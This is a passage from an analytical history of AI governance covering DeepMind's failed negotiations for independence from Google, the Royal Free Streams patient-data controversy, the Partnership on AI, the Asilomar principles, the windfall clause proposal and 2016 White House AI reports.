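The funding of $1.5 billion a year was more than twice DeepMind's 2019 loss and must have looked generous. It looks small now, since OpenAI's projected loss for 2026 alone was nearly as much as DeepMind would have received over the decade. DeepMind would probably have had to ask for more well before the ten years were up, and Google could have demanded control in return.

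### What DeepMind and Pichai wanted

DeepMind's leaders held that shareholders alone should not decide how AGI is used, because it would affect everybody. Page and Brin owned special shares that gave them just over half of Alphabet's votes, so together they could outvote all the other shareholders. Page had protected DeepMind, but its founders could hardly rely on his sympathy as a permanent safeguard, and he stopped running Alphabet in December 2019.

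This is a good argument against leaving everything to the owners. It is a weaker argument for DeepMind's own designs, which would have given three of the nine board seats to the laboratory's leaders, whom the public had not chosen.

Pichai answered that AI was central to Google's products and that Google could not spare the scientists. He had been saying publicly since 2016 that computing was becoming "AI-first". Search, translation and speech recognition already depended on neural networks, and few people could do the work. From his point of view, DeepMind was asking Google to spend $15 billion on a laboratory it already owned and then have less control over it.

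Mallaby records tense exchanges between Hassabis and Pichai around 2017, in which Pichai comes across as rather short-sighted about how far AI might go. But even without believing in AGI, Pichai had reason enough to refuse DeepMind independence, because its people were valuable to Google's ordinary products.

He has mostly turned out to be right on the commercial point. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, recounts that Google declared a "code red" after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and that by late 2025 its Gemini 3 model was good enough for OpenAI to declare one too. Google caught up with a laboratory it had made by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, and it is hard to see how it could have merged them if DeepMind had belonged to a board of trustees. None of this answers DeepMind's argument, though, which was about who should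 decide how AGI is used.

### Why Google could wait

Google's greatest advantage in the talks was that it would still own DeepMind if they failed, so it could get what it wanted by never fully agreeing to any proposal.

DeepMind's best threat was that its employees would leave with Hassabis. Hodson, who spoke to 25 people for his 2019 article, found that many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to the parent company. Google was better off with them at a partly independent DeepMind than at Facebook or Apple. Hodson also counted favourable publicity as leverage, and AlphaGo had brought a great deal of it. But while each success made DeepMind more embarrassing to lose, it also made the company more valuable to keep, which gave Pichai less reason to let it go.

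The founders also had legal leverage from the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, the contract underlying the sale. But it protected only AGI, which DeepMind did not have, and DeepMind's ordinary inventions belonged to a company that Google owned. Founders who left would probably also have lost their seats on the panel that the contract created.

Google controlled the computers, the salaries and part of the founders' money. The founders were due to complete their "earn-out" from the 2014 sale, after which they could leave with everything it had paid them. Hodson put Hassabis's stock at around £100 million, and one of his sources suggested that Alphabet had pushed the earn-out date back by two years. Hodson doubted that money would determine what Hassabis did. Money may have mattered more to the researchers he would have needed to take with him, since many would have had to give up Google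 shares for a job at a laboratory funded by pledges.

So the plan to walk away was a weak threat unless a large group left together, and each person had reason to wait and see who else would go. Without a credible threat, DeepMind could only try to persuade an executive who was responsible for the products that needed DeepMind's staff.

### The ethics council that lasted nine days

On 26 March 2019, while the talks were still going on, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight people from outside the company who were to meet four times that year to discuss the ethics of its AI work. The council could give advice but could not stop a project. One member was Joanna Bryson, the researcher who had called DeepMind's ban on military work a red herring.

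More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against another member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. A third member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. On 4 April Google dissolved the council, which had never met.

Google had chosen all eight members, and many of its employees rejected the choice. The independent members of a 3-3-3 board could have faced the same opposition, with much more at stake. The council had no authority and lasted only nine days, too short a time to earn trust, so its collapse doesn't show that outside oversight can't work. But it probably made Google's executives warier of outsiders just when DeepMind was asking them to give outsiders votes.

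### Two accounts of the end

Parmy Olson of the Wall Street Journal made the negotiation public in May 2021. She reported, in an article summarised by The Verge, that DeepMind had told its staff in late April that the talks were over and that Google had rejected its request for more independence. One of DeepMind's proposals had been a legal structure like a non-profit's. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spin-out as another. A different board, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, would now oversee DeepMind's future work. Its members were mostly senior Google executives.

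A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that "of course we've discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group". If Mallaby is right about the $5 billion in outside pledges, the talks were much more serious than the routine discussions this statement suggests.

Olson relied on unnamed people who knew of the plans, whereas Mallaby interviewed Hassabis himself, for more than thirty hours according to a review that shares the biography's title, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). That access helps to explain why the book includes a code name, a seat count and a list of backers, when the newspaper had reported the structures only in general terms.

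Olson and Mallaby also give different reasons for Google's refusal. Olson reports that Google told DeepMind independence made no sense after all the money Google had spent. Mallaby writes that Pichai said AI was central to Google's products and that he could not spare the scientists. Google may well have given both reasons, but they differ on whether a deal was ever possible. Outside investors could have repaid Google's spending, and a licence could have given it a return, but no sum of money would have produced a second team of scientists. If Pichai's main worry was losing the scientists, DeepMind may have spent years improving an offer that he was never going to accept.

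The two accounts differ most in how the story ends. Olson described a defeat. Mallaby's book came out five years later, after Hassabis had come to think that the structures he had fought for were not the answer. Hassabis may be right, but after losing a long negotiation he had a motive to decide that what he had sought wasn't worth having. Olson's sources may have been disappointed employees with the opposite motive. Both accounts agree that DeepMind asked for legal independence and did not get it.

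### Influence instead of independence

Hassabis later came to think that safety doesn't come from governance structures, and that he can do more through influence inside the company. Some evidence supports him. Two people who attended the first meeting of DeepMind's safety board soon backed a competitor, and Google's outside council collapsed before it met. OpenAI's non-profit board had the kind of legal power that DeepMind wanted, but it could not keep Altman out after dismissing him in 2023. A board also depends on the laboratory for information, while the person running the laboratory can see a problem early and act the same day.

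Demis Hassabis's influence grew for a time. In a 2023 memo, which Google DeepMind published, he told staff about the merger with Google Brain, and he became head of the combined laboratory. If DeepMind had become independent, Google would have kept building its most advanced AI without him, and the race would have had one more competitor.

Suleyman took a different lesson from the same failure. He wrote in *The Coming Wave* that the plan had been too much for Google at the time, and that companies tend to fall back on ordinary shareholder control because it is simple and clear. In 2022 he tried another structure, co-founding Inflection AI as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Two years later Microsoft hired him and most of the staff that Inflection's charter was supposed to guide, though the charter itself remained in force.

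The objection to Hassabis's view is that outsiders must rely on his own account of what his influence achieves. People can read a charter and sometimes enforce it in court, but they cannot inspect a conversation between Hassabis and Pichai.

A dispute in 2026 was something like a test of this. The US Defense Department wanted AI companies to accept contracts for any lawful use, and Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to stop Google from signing one without firm limits. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes writing a 25-page proposal with two main rules. Google's AI would not select and attack targets without human control, or search bulk data to build profiles of people who weren't already under investigation. A review body of seven senior staff would advise on contracts, and employees would learn from a yearly report if executives had overridden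 its advice.

On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him on to their subordinates, and he never received an evaluation. The press reported on 27 April that Google had signed the contract, and Turner found out late at night from a group on the messaging app Signal. The contract allows the system to be used for "any lawful government purpose". It includes a statement that the Pentagon should not use the system for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto the government's lawful decisions.

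Turner resigned over the deal and gives only his own side. He paraphrases private conversations and acknowledges that readers can't verify his descriptions. Hassabis may also have argued against the terms in private and lost, but an outsider can't tell whether he did.

There is also evidence that internal pressure can work. In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. According to a Bloomberg report that Turner quotes, it withdrew after an internal ethics review, although the official reason was a lack of "resourcing". The public would have had only that misleading explanation if a reporter hadn't seen the records.

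A person's influence also depends on the post they hold. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman, as Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president who reports to Pichai, and the laboratory no longer has a chief executive of its own. Three of its engineers told Nolan that the change moved power to Google's headquarters in California and reduced the laboratory's independence. One called it a "small step" in a longer trend. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said the laboratory would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research.

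Google doesn't seem to have forced Hassabis out. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, cites two people familiar with his thinking who said he had been handing over duties for at least a year and had found little satisfaction as a technology executive. He also became Alphabet's chief scientist, so Pichai may still listen to him. But if his influence kept Google's AI safe, a change in his own interests was enough to weaken that safeguard. Under a global interest company, the trustees and the charter would have remained after he moved on.

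DeepMind is far from the company its founders had planned. Its accounts describe its business as providing research and development services to other companies in the group (DeepMind, 2025).

Google has since accepted a more independent structure for a much smaller venture. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left the company on the day Hassabis stepped back. Dean founded Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation in which Google will invest. He told The New York Times that the new company might make decisions that were "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests". He had to resign from Google to get that freedom, and Google kept Gemini.

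## DeepMind's hospital project and the claim of public benefit

While DeepMind's founders were privately negotiating for independence from Google, the company was asking British hospitals to trust it with patients' records. Suleyman, who led the health work, said DeepMind could "radically transform" the National Health Service (NHS), Britain's tax-funded health system. Its partnership with the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals in north London, is the best test from this period of whether public benefit could justify giving a large company so much access to medical data.

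### The app and the records

DeepMind built the Royal Free a phone app called Streams. It was for acute kidney injury (AKI), sudden damage that stops the kidneys working properly and has few early symptoms. Doctors link AKI to about 40,000 deaths a year in the UK. They detect it mainly by measuring creatinine, a waste product of muscles that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. In 2014 NHS England told hospitals to adopt a standard algorithm, which compares a patient's new result with a baseline from earlier tests:

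$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{new creatinine}}{\text{baseline creatinine}}$$

A ratio of 1.5 or more normally triggers an alert. If a patient's level is usually 80 and is now 130, the ratio is about 1.6. The arithmetic is easy, but hospitals get hundreds of test results a day, and the right doctor may not see an important one for hours. Streams sent the alert and the patient's history to a clinician's phone. It used no AI, so DeepMind was an odd choice of supplier.

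*Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) traces the deal to July 2015, when Royal Free clinicians approached DeepMind. On 29 September the trust signed an eight-page agreement with Google UK, and on 18 November patient data began to flow to servers that Google had hired. Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law* describes the data as partial records of about 1.6 million people. They identified the patients and included every blood test from the previous five years, as well as admissions to critical care and emergency departments.

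In public, DeepMind and the trust talked mostly about kidneys, but their agreement allowed DeepMind to build tools for "a range of diagnoses and organ systems" and did not rule out using AI on the data.

Nobody told the patients that DeepMind had their records. DeepMind announced the project in February 2016 without mentioning how many records it held. The public found out in April from a New Scientist investigation by Hodson, the journalist who later revealed the contract behind DeepMind's sale to Google. In May, more than five months after the transfer began, the trust pointed out that patients could opt out.

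### What the regulator found

Two official bodies looked into the deal after the campaign group medConfidential complained in June 2016. The group's *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* (2017) reports that the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health records, found that the transfer had an "inappropriate legal basis".

The trust had relied on "direct care", under which NHS staff who treat a patient can share that person's records without asking. Someone with a broken leg, for example, expects the radiographer to see their notes. But Streams did not go into regular use until early 2017. Until then, according to HSF Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017), the records were for clinical safety tests of the app, a use few patients would have expected.

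On 3 July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had broken the Data Protection Act 1998. Its statement, reproduced in WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017), criticised the trust for not adequately informing patients that their data would be part of a test. The ICO found breaches of four of the Act's principles:

- The trust had not processed the data fairly and lawfully.
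- It had supplied more records than the tests needed.
- Patients could not object to something they did not know about.
- The contract did too little to limit what DeepMind processed.

The ICO held the Royal Free responsible because it treated the hospital as the "data controller" and DeepMind as its "data processor". Under the 1998 Act, a controller decided why and how to use personal data and had to obey the Act. A processor handled the data on the controller's behalf and had almost no direct duties.

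Powles and Hodson thought DeepMind was arguably a joint controller, because it used its expertise to decide how to store, structure and present the data. They cited the ICO's example of a car rental firm that hires a company to track its vehicles. The rental firm sets the overall purpose, but the tracking company is still a controller because it decides what to collect and how to analyse it. DeepMind replied that a processor may choose the technical means, as long as its customer decides what the data is for and which data to use.

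DeepMind probably had the better legal argument, since the ICO and a lawyer hired by DeepMind's own review panel both accepted it. The result was still awkward, because the hospital bore nearly all the legal responsibility but knew far less about data than Google's subsidiary did.

The ICO did not fine the trust or make it stop using Streams. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Royal Free* (2017), the ICO instead required a proper legal basis, an account of how the trust would keep patients' confidence in future trials, a privacy assessment and an outside audit. The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and concluded in 2018 that the trust's current use of Streams was lawful, though it recommended improvements.

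On the day of the ruling, DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated the rules on patient data and had built a tool for clinicians without making itself accountable to patients. "We got that wrong," it said. The admission was much more candid than its staff's complaint about Powles and Hodson's article seven weeks earlier.

### How much data, and whose advantage

DeepMind had asked the journal that published the article to take "editorial action", alleging 37 errors and a series of breaches of the journal's guidelines. In *Editorial DeepMind*, Kun (2018) printed the whole complaint and defended the decision to publish the article.

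The main disagreement was about why DeepMind needed everybody's records. The trust said AKI affects about one in six inpatients. If the same proportion held across all 1.6 million people, around 1.3 million would never need the app. Some of the 1.6 million had left the area or died. Powles and Hodson suggested that Streams fetch a patient's history only after the patient had the relevant blood test. They argued that the trust's reasoning would also justify DeepMind holding the records of every NHS patient in case they fell ill one day.

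DeepMind answered that nobody can know which patients will be among the one in six who develop AKI. A fit 25-year-old can develop it after appendicitis, and about a quarter of elderly people with a hip fracture get it, so even a record of a broken bone can matter. Every hospital computer system holds data on people who are not currently ill. DeepMind also said that waiting for a blood test before fetching a patient's history would be unsafe.

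The reply is a good defence of an app that doctors are using on the wards. It is weaker on the five years of history, because the national algorithm uses data from at most the past year for its baseline. The older data gave doctors context but did not help to trigger the alert. The reply also does not show why the safety tests needed so many real patients, when DeepMind had said it developed the product on simulated data.

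DeepMind argued that hospitals do not ask for consent to use routine software and could not practically do so on this scale. That may be true, but the trust could have told people what it was doing. In 2015 a project to link health records around Bristol wrote to everyone in the area and let them opt out.

Powles and Hodson complained that the contract did too little to prevent Google from looking at the records, but they did not accuse it of doing so. DeepMind pointed out that the 2015 agreement required it to follow the trust's instructions, kept the data within Europe and gave the trust a right to inspect. Powles and Hodson (2018) answered in *Response to DeepMind* that independent critics like themselves still had no way to scrutinise a company's data arrangements. A stricter contract replaced the original in November 2016, which suggests that both parties saw room for improvement.

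Powles and Hodson's argument about competition bears most directly on the concentration of AI. DeepMind also had research projects with other hospitals that did involve AI. Moorfields Eye Hospital gave it one million anonymised eye scans, and DeepMind would keep the algorithms it trained on them. A rival could ask for the same scans but would start later and with less money. Powles and Hodson had heard that start-ups were already avoiding areas where DeepMind worked. They proposed that the NHS take a stake in the resulting products or get them cheaply, and that several developers work on the same data at once.

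DeepMind replied that it had no first-mover advantage. IBM, Microsoft, GE and Siemens had been selling to health services for decades, and DeepMind did not ask its hospital partners to work only with it. Moorfields also kept control of the scans after DeepMind cleaned up the dataset, which other eye researchers soon used. The public therefore kept the data, in improved form, but did not own the trained system, which was likely to be more valuable.

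### What patients gained

When the ICO ruled, nobody had published a measurement of whether Streams helped patients. A year later DeepMind still had only preliminary data and encouraging stories from nurses. Rosalind Raine of University College London, who was leading the formal evaluation, had also signed DeepMind's complaint to the journal as one of the company's clinical advisers, so the evaluation was not fully independent.

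The results came out in 2019, with DeepMind employees among the authors. The evaluators compared emergency patients with AKI before and after the app's introduction, and with patients at a hospital without it. Staff recognised AKI sooner, and the share of emergency cases they missed fell from 12.4 percent to 3.3 percent. The average cost of treating a patient fell by about £2,000, not counting the cost of the technology. But kidney recovery, survival and length of stay did not suddenly improve, and the gradual trends in recovery did not differ significantly between the two hospitals.

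The comparison included only about five months of patient outcomes after the launch, so it could have missed a modest effect. It also could not separate the app's effect from that of the specialist response team that the Royal Free introduced with it. An ordinary hospital might get the alerts but have no such team to act on them. Powles and Hodson had suggested that more nurses to keep patients hydrated might do as much good as new algorithms.

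Streams seems to have made care faster and perhaps cheaper. This benefit is real but modest, and it does not justify the way the project began. The trust could have achieved the same benefit while testing the app on fewer records and telling patients about it.

### The reviewers and the tie to Google

DeepMind had tried to reassure the public by appointing an Independent Review Panel in February 2016. It named the nine reviewers from the start, unlike the members of its secret AGI safety board. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the panel. The others included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal The Lancet; Donal O'Donoghue, a kidney specialist; and Mike Bracken, who had run the British government's digital service.

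The reviewers had broad access to DeepMind's health work and could hire outside experts at the company's expense. They signed no confidentiality agreements, and their only fixed duty was to publish a report each year. They could not block a contract or stop a project.

Sergey Brin objected to outside overseers because he thought they would serve their own reputations. A reviewer who wants to look tough may exaggerate a small fault. Powles and Hodson worried instead that reviewers picked by DeepMind would enjoy the prestige of the connection and be reluctant to criticise the company. Both incentives are real, but a company can't remove the first incentive by controlling what reviewers say, because reviewers who aren't free to criticise aren't independent. Reviewers should be free to speak and publish their evidence, so that others can judge whether the criticism is fair.

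The panel used some of its freedom. It commissioned a legal opinion and a security audit for its first report, in July 2017, and criticised the unclear agreement and DeepMind's poor engagement with the public. But a journalist had exposed the scale of the data transfer more than a year earlier, before the panel first met.

In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked how far DeepMind Health could resist if its owner, Alphabet, told it to break a promise, and whether a new chief executive could undo its commitments. DeepMind had promised on its website that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", yet its breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud. The panel saw no sign of a plan to sell data or use it for advertising. It urged DeepMind to explain how it would make money and to entrench its separation from Alphabet, so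 that neither a change of leadership nor an order from Alphabet could undo its promises.

The same report shows how much the panel depended on DeepMind. Its members were to receive £6,157 a year, and they agreed to give the company at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. Suleyman, DeepMind's head of applied AI, ran the work they were reviewing and would have the final say over new reviewers.

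In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) thanked the reviewers for their "robust challenges". He said the hospitals remained in full control of their data and promised more clarity about the contracts. He did not offer to entrench the separation from Alphabet.

Five months later, in November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to a new division, Google Health, and that the panel would close. Powles said this broke the promise to keep the data away from Google. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the data and that it would not move without their agreement. Most of the hospitals signed new contracts with Google in 2019, but Yeovil, a smaller hospital in the west of England, declined.

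There is no public evidence that Google linked the records to people's accounts, so it may have kept the promise in the narrow sense. But DeepMind had also promised never to associate the data with Google's "products or services", and Streams was now a Google product. The panel had described this risk accurately but could do nothing about it. Its members were free to criticise, but DeepMind could close the panel at any time.

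In 2021 Google broke up Google Health and announced that it would shut down Streams. The monopoly over British health data that Powles and Hodson had feared did not come about, but the California company's decision forced the Royal Free to replace a tool its staff used.

### The patients' claim

The ICO's ruling brought the patients no compensation. In 2021 a former Royal Free patient, Andrew Prismall, began a data protection claim on behalf of everyone in the dataset. He dropped it after the UK Supreme Court blocked a similar case against Google, then sued Google UK and DeepMind in 2022 for misuse of private information.

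English law lets one person sue on behalf of a whole group without its members signing up, but only if they all have the same interest in the claim. Prismall's lawyers therefore had to base their case on what was true of all 1.6 million patients, rather than on those with the most sensitive records. Some patients had made only a single visit about something minor, which they might even have discussed in public.

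In May 2023 the High Court held that a patient in that minimal position had no realistic prospect of winning, and it dismissed the claim for everyone. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in December 2024. Neither court ruled that the transfer had been lawful, or that a patient with a more sensitive record would have lost.

The trust did not need to distinguish between patients when it handed over their records, but their claim as a group failed because of the differences between them. Someone whose record showed an HIV test or an overdose could have sued alone. Few people would risk the legal costs for what might be a small award, and the usual six-year time limit has probably now passed.

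## Industry pledges to share the benefits, and proposals for public control

DeepMind had promised hospitals that it would keep patients' data away from Google's products, a promise specific enough for outsiders to tell when the company fell short. The joint promises AI companies made in the same years were much broader, and were meant to let the public benefit from AI even if a few firms went on building it. Others thought governments should do more, by funding research, supporting workers who lost their jobs, or stopping the largest firms from buying their rivals.

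### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, on 28 September 2016. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, reported that it would recommend best practices on matters such as fairness, privacy and reliability, and that it did not intend to lobby governments. Each firm took one seat on the ten-member board, with LeCun representing Facebook and someone from DeepMind representing Google. In the launch announcement, which AmCham Norway reproduced, the firms promised the other five seats to outsiders.

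Apple joined the Partnership on AI in 2017, and the board grew to six company directors and six outsiders. The outsiders included Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union and Jason Furman, who had just left as President Obama's chief economist. Another was Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, which was a non-profit but competed with several of the companies for researchers.

The Partnership on AI's bylaws still require equal numbers of company and outside directors, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. This prevents the companies from outvoting everyone else, but the directors have limited power. They approve the overall strategy and new members but do not decide what individual projects conclude. That stops company directors from burying findings that would hurt profits and outside directors from insisting on tougher ones.

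The founding companies funded the Partnership with multi-year grants. Corporate money comes with no conditions on how it is spent, so a company can't buy a particular result, though it can stop giving.

Members of the Partnership on AI also "endeavor to uphold" its eight *Tenets*. The first commits them to seek to ensure that AI benefits and empowers as many people as possible, and another commits them to opposing AI that would violate human rights. The Partnership's account of its governance mentions no penalty for a member that ignores a tenet. The Partnership could publish advice and bring competitors together with their critics, but it could not make a company open its records, cancel a product or share its profits.

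The companies would probably not have joined a body that could punish them, and a forum without that power can still be useful. Terah Lyons, the first executive director of the Partnership on AI, told Congress in 2018 that it would be a resource to policymakers. It eventually took some firm positions. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* notes that it opposed using algorithms to assess the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial. This was a serious position, but it had little effect on the founders' own businesses because such tools came mostly from other suppliers.

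In January 2018 Brockman emailed Musk a list of possible OpenAI board members. One was the woman who ran the Partnership, which he described as "originally created by Demis to steal OpenAI's thunder". The remark is in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, but OpenAI blacked it out when it published the same email in 2024.

The timing fits, since the Partnership appeared nine months after OpenAI, and DeepMind was involved from the start. But Brockman was a competitor and gave no evidence, and five large companies must have had their own reasons to join. Parloff thought they wanted, at least in part, to calm public fears about AI. Brockman evidently didn't think the Partnership was a sham, since he added that its head "would bring a lot of outside credibility".

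Two members left in 2020. Baidu, the first Chinese company to join, did not renew its membership in the spring, citing the cost. On 13 October the digital rights group Access Now resigned after about a year and published its resignation letter. It had hoped to influence how companies behaved, but did not find that the Partnership had changed its members' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and had concluded that a group whose members held such different views would never recommend one.

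The disagreement over a ban would arise in any body that included both the sellers of a technology and people who want to prohibit it. The first complaint is more damaging, because changing how companies behave was the main reason for a campaign group to take part. Lyons replied that the Partnership worked closely with companies to adjust their behaviour. But IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped or paused sales of facial recognition to American police in June 2020 during mass protests over the killing of George Floyd, not after a recommendation from the Partnership.

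The Partnership still exists. The Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 24* (2025) describes work on safety, digital media and the economic effects of AI.

### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought more than 100 researchers, executives and others to Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to seek agreement on principles for AI. Its staff had collected dozens of opinions from recent reports on AI and condensed them into a draft list. Attendees commented on the draft beforehand, revised it in small groups at the meeting and then voted. The Institute kept the 23 principles that at least 90 percent supported. Hassabis, Musk, Sutskever and LeCun all signed.

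Three of them concern who gains from AI:

- **Shared benefit:** AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible.
- **Shared prosperity:** The wealth that AI creates should be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity.
- **Common good:** Superintelligence should be developed only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, and for all humanity rather than one state or organisation.

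The first repeats the Partnership's first tenet almost word for word, and the third closely follows the principle in Bostrom's 2014 book. The Asilomar list also influenced the Partnership. Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* found that several of the themes the Partnership chose in May 2017 closely resembled those on the list.

The 90 percent rule makes the agreement impressive, but it also helps explain why the principles are so general. If 100 people vote, any 11 can block a principle. A proposal that would have cost the companies a specific amount of money would have needed the support of nearly all the voters who worked for them.

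It is hard to say what would break the first two pledges. A company that charges $200 a month for its best model could argue that the income funds a free version, and so benefits as many people as possible. A company that shares nothing this year could say it will share later. For a breach to be clear, the prosperity principle would have to specify who pays whom, how much and by when, and who checks. A promise to give a named fund 10 percent of all profits above $100 billion, within a year and with audited accounts, would meet that standard.

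The common good principle is a little firmer. A laboratory that built a superintelligence for one country's army to help that country dominate others would plainly break it. But a company could reply that its country's lead is good for everyone, much as Hassabis and Manyika argued in 2025 that democracies should lead in AI.

Supporters can fairly say that vague norms often come before precise rules. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, and OpenAI's charter, published that year, made some similar commitments. Critics can also remind signatories of what they endorsed, which puts some pressure on them, though much less than a contract would.

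### Why sharing might be cheap, and why early

A promise to share has a better chance if keeping it costs the winner little. Bostrom and colleagues argue that superintelligence could make the world so rich that it would. They imagine an economy in which 5 percent of output would pay every person on Earth $40,000 a year. With 7.6 billion people, that takes

$$\frac{7.6\text{ billion} \times \$40{,}000}{0.05} \approx \$6{,}080\text{ trillion}$$

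or about 75 times world output in 2017. The economy would have to double about six times. Output per person has recently doubled roughly every 35 years, so at that pace it would take two centuries. The argument therefore needs the explosive growth that they assume superintelligence would bring.

In such a world, they argue, the most important thing is that the winner shares at least a little. If a state is so rich that 0.1 percent of its output could give everyone else an excellent life, sharing 0.1 percent instead of nothing matters enormously, while sharing 10 percent instead of 1 percent may hardly matter. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a very small number. They think it could come about either because many parties with different values each keep some influence, or because one extremely powerful party happens to be generous.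 In the second case, everyone would depend on that party's character.

Foreign aid is a rough test of how much people share as they get richer. Rich countries together have never reached the United Nations target of 0.7 percent of national income, although they are far richer than when the UN set it in 1970. They give about a third of one percent, which is small but not negligible. People seem to be less generous than they could afford to be, but not completely selfish.

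Bostrom and colleagues also explain why the promise should come early. While nobody knows who will win, an agreement to share works like insurance. Suppose that ten founders have $1 billion each and equal chances of winning another $1 trillion, and that each founder values every doubling of wealth equally. If the winner keeps everything, each founder can expect about one doubling. If the winner keeps half and splits the rest among the other nine, the figure is about six:

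$$0.1\log_2 1001 \approx 1.0, \qquad 0.1\log_2 501 + 0.9\log_2 56.6 \approx 6.1$$

All ten should want the deal before anyone has won, but afterwards the winner would have to be persuaded to give up one doubling out of ten for nothing in return.

Bostrom and colleagues say only that such a scheme would be generally advantageous. The further claim that it would be easier to obtain is plausible for individuals but weaker for companies. A large investor may already own shares in several of the competing companies, which provide much of the same insurance. Founders also tend to overrate their own chances. People outside the race, who need the insurance most, have nothing to offer in exchange. By 2026 it was also much easier to guess which few companies might win than in 2016, so part of the best period for a bargain had probably passed.

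### The windfall clause

O'Keefe, Cihon, Dafoe, Flynn and colleagues turned the idea into a proposed contract in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). An AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they became larger than any company had ever earned. Bostrom's book had briefly suggested something similar, with a threshold of a trillion dollars a year.

The report sets the thresholds as shares of world output, so they rise as the world economy grows. Its illustrative schedule works like income tax bands. A company gives nothing from profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything higher. If world output is $100 trillion, the bands begin at $100 billion, $1 trillion and $10 trillion. A company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe 1 percent of $900 billion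 plus 20 percent of the next $1 trillion, or $209 billion in total.

| Annual profit | Payment | Share of profit | Payment per person (8 billion people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | 0% | Nothing |
| $1 trillion | $9 billion | 0.9% | $1 |
| $2 trillion | $209 billion | 10% | $26 |
| $10 trillion | $1.8 trillion | 18% | $226 |
| $20 trillion | $6.8 trillion | 34% | $851 |

Saudi Aramco, the oil company, made a profit of about $161 billion in 2022, one of the largest annual profits on record, and would have owed around $0.6 billion. A company can therefore sign at almost no expected cost, and may gain goodwill with its staff and the government. In the last row, the payment is 6.8 percent of world output. In the much larger economy that Bostrom and colleagues imagine, that share would be about $54,000 per person.

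The clause could be hard to enforce, because a company that earns a fifth of the world's income could probably defy any court or move somewhere with friendlier ones. Defenders can reply that no law or tax would bind such a company either, and that courts could still enforce the contract if profits grew slowly enough. Accounting may be a more ordinary problem. A company that spends everything it earns on chips reports no profit, and OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026. The clause could use another measure, such as the company's market value, but its drafters would have to anticipate the problem before the company exploited it.

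Sharing the benefits also does less to make a race safer than it might seem. In the 2013 racing model, developers cut fewer corners if they mind losing less. But a rival's owners would get the same $851 as everyone else, which would hardly make up for losing. They would mind losing much less only if they cared where the rest of the money went.

No leading AI company has publicly adopted the clause, although OpenAI's 2019 limit on investors' returns came closest. The clause distributes only money, so people who received it would have no more say over the AI than before.

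### What the White House proposed in 2016

Governments can already redistribute profits through taxes. In late 2016, the Obama administration considered how AI might change what governments need to do. It published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* and a research plan in October, and *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* in December.

The October report recommended more government spending on basic research. Federal agencies had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. That was a little over four times DeepMind's operating expenses for 2016, which Karpathy put at around $250 million excluding computing. The report also asked companies to tell the government about their progress, including any milestones they expected to reach soon. It accepted the view that general AI was at least decades away and said that fears of superintelligence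 should have little effect on current policy.

In the December report on wages and jobs, economists estimated that automation threatened 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour but 4 percent of those paying more than $40. They recommended training, stronger unemployment insurance and support for competition between firms. These measures would have helped Americans who lost work, but American taxes would not have helped people abroad. A windfall clause could also pay people in other countries who share the risk, such as a village girl in Azerbaijan.

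President Trump took office a month later, and his administration did not have to follow any of it. But some of the ideas survived, and the research plan was updated by the Trump administration in 2019 and the Biden administration in 2023. The request for companies to report their progress voluntarily was a weaker idea, because it left the government relying on the firms to tell it what they could do.

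### Competition law

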